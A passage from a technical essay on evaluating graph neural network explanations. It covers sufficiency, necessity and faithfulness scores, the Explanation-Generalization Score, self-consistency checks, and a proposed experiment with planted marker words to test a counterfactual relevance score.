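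The choice matters even for one explanation. In the citation example, deleting the explanation {a, b} from the full input gives a symmetric KL divergence of 1.83, so the explanation looks necessary. Deleting only one of its two papers, chosen at random, gives 0.02. A lender could mislead applicants by picking the settings that make its explanations look faithful and not disclosing those settings.

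Perfect faithfulness isn't always a sensible goal either. Azzolin and colleagues prove that for *injective* GNNs, which give different outputs to different inputs, perfectly faithful explanations are uninformative. Strict sufficiency requires that no change outside the explanation affects the output. In an injective network every change has some effect, so only an explanation that includes the whole input can qualify. A ν slightly below zero may therefore be the best a short explanation can achieve.

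A proof in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* shows that a minimal explanation can score zero on faithfulness, the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity. Suppose a classifier labels a graph positive if it has at least one link, and a given graph has ten. Any single link is a smallest possible explanation, and it is fully sufficient. But deleting it leaves nine others, so the label doesn't change and the link's necessity is zero. Its faithfulness is therefore also zero. An explanation would have to contain all ten links to score above zero.

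In general, an explanation has nonzero necessity only if it contains something from every minimal part of the input that guarantees the label whatever else is present. In the citation example, a and b each guarantee the label "databases", so {a, b} meets this condition but {b, c} doesn't. By contrast, μ can be high for any one of the ten links, because the explanation can leave out the other nine.

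Planted shapes are an especially easy case. When the label depends on whether a graph contains a certain shape, the smallest part that keeps the label guarantees it, whatever else the graph contains. Other rules don't give this guarantee. For example, if every node must have a link for a graph to be positive, a single link on its own is positive, but adding an isolated node makes the graph negative. A sufficiency score that works well on planted shapes may therefore fail on models whose decisions depend on a property of the whole graph.

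### Judging explanations on new data

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes judging an explanation method by whether its explanations help a new model on unfamiliar data. The experimenters train one GNN normally and another with a penalty for being sensitive to nodes outside the explanations. They then test both on graphs that differ from the training data, for example in the number of planted shapes or the weight of the molecules. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage improvement:

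EGS = 100 × (performance with guidance − performance without) / performance without

The reasoning is that a real cause stays connected to the label when other properties of the data change, whereas a coincidental pattern may not. The study covered 11,200 trained models. With correct explanations as guidance, one GNN design improved in all 32 combinations of dataset and shift in the main comparison, by between 0.01% and 10.58%. But each figure is the best result from the three remaining test sets. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent, the best would still be positive seven times out of eight.

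On TRIANGLE, an artificial dataset with planted triangles, many explanation methods scored exactly zero. The experimenters had reduced each method's output to its most common connected pattern, often just a path of three nodes. Such paths occur almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and the penalty had no effect. Because the zeros result from this procedure, they are little evidence of how good the explanations are. Another GNN design, GIN, scored below zero on two of the shifts for one set of molecules, even with the correct explanations.

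EGS measures whether explanations identify causes in the data, not whether they are faithful to the model. If a model relies on a coincidence, an explanation that reveals it is faithful, but training a new model on that explanation would probably lower EGS. The opposite error is also possible, because a GNN can identify the part of the graph that determines the label while other parts still influence its prediction, as Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2024.

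*Self-consistency* takes less work to check because it needs no new model. The evaluator gives a self-explaining GNN its own explanation as input and compares the second explanation with the first. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, the scores of planted links on BA-2Motifs stayed stable, while those of some irrelevant links changed. But when training put too much weight on short explanations, the planted links' scores also became unstable, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%.

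### A test for counterfactual relevance

No published study seems to have checked μ against known causes. The usual artificial datasets don't suit it, because their planted shapes (houses, cycles, grids and triangles) all contain cycles, which Liu and colleagues forbid in explanations. A marker word in a linked paper would be a better planted cause. A paper could be labelled "databases" if at least one paper linked to it contains the marker word. An explanation with two linked papers would then stay within the limit of four nodes.

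The first check would use a GNN with weights set by hand, because the rule it follows is known exactly. Suppose its log-odds for "databases" are 2 when the rule is met and −2 otherwise, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Each pair in the table compares an explanation containing two linked papers with the same explanation after one of them is removed.

| Rule for "databases" | Relevant papers in the full input | Explanation | Removed paper | μ | Does removing that paper from the full input change the label? |
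|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one marker | one marker | marker, irrelevant | irrelevant | 0 | no |
| at least one marker | one marker | marker, irrelevant | marker | 3.05 | yes |
| at least one marker | two markers | marker, irrelevant | marker | 3.05 | no |
| two different markers together | both markers | both markers | either marker | 3.05 | yes |
| more markers than opposing words | two markers, one opposing | marker, opposing | opposing | −3.05 | no |

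μ separates the irrelevant paper from the others, but its absolute value is the same for a sole cause, a cause with a backup, half of a joint cause and evidence against the label. The test should therefore ask whether μ identifies papers that the model uses, not whether the model needs them.

Trained models are the harder case, because they may respond strangely to fragments. The experiment could proceed in four steps:

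1. Generate neighbourhoods of equal size, each in a positive and a negative version that differ only in the marker word.
2. Train several GNN designs and keep the models whose label on the full input changes when the experimenters edit the marker, but not when they edit other words.
3. Build the pairs by hand, so that no search for high scores influences the result.
4. Compare the μ of the correct pair with that of each control.

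All the pairs should have explanations of the same size and remove one paper, so that fragment size and the divisor don't affect the comparison. One control would remove a random irrelevant paper, and another would remove a paper containing a decoy word that appears in every neighbourhood, like the green and violet nodes in RBGV. The experimenters should also compute μ for the correct pair on a model trained for a task where the marker is irrelevant.

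A further condition would separate the model's reasons from the planted ones. A second word would always accompany the marker during training, so a model could learn to use either. Editing each word separately would show which one the model relies on. The pair that removes that word should score higher, even if the word isn't the planted cause.

The results would support μ if the correct pair beat the controls in nearly every neighbourhood and for every GNN design, and if its μ fell to the random control's level on the model that ignores the marker. Winning about half of the comparisons would be no better than chance. The results would also count against μ if decoys often won, or if the correct pair kept a high μ on the model that ignores the marker, since the score would then reflect the model's reaction to small fragments.

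Since μ has no agreed threshold, the experimenters could choose one using half of the neighbourhoods, then test it on the other half and report how many correct pairs it accepts and wrong pairs it rejects. They should do the same for the change in probability between the two explanations. If that simpler measure did as well, there would be little reason to use μ.
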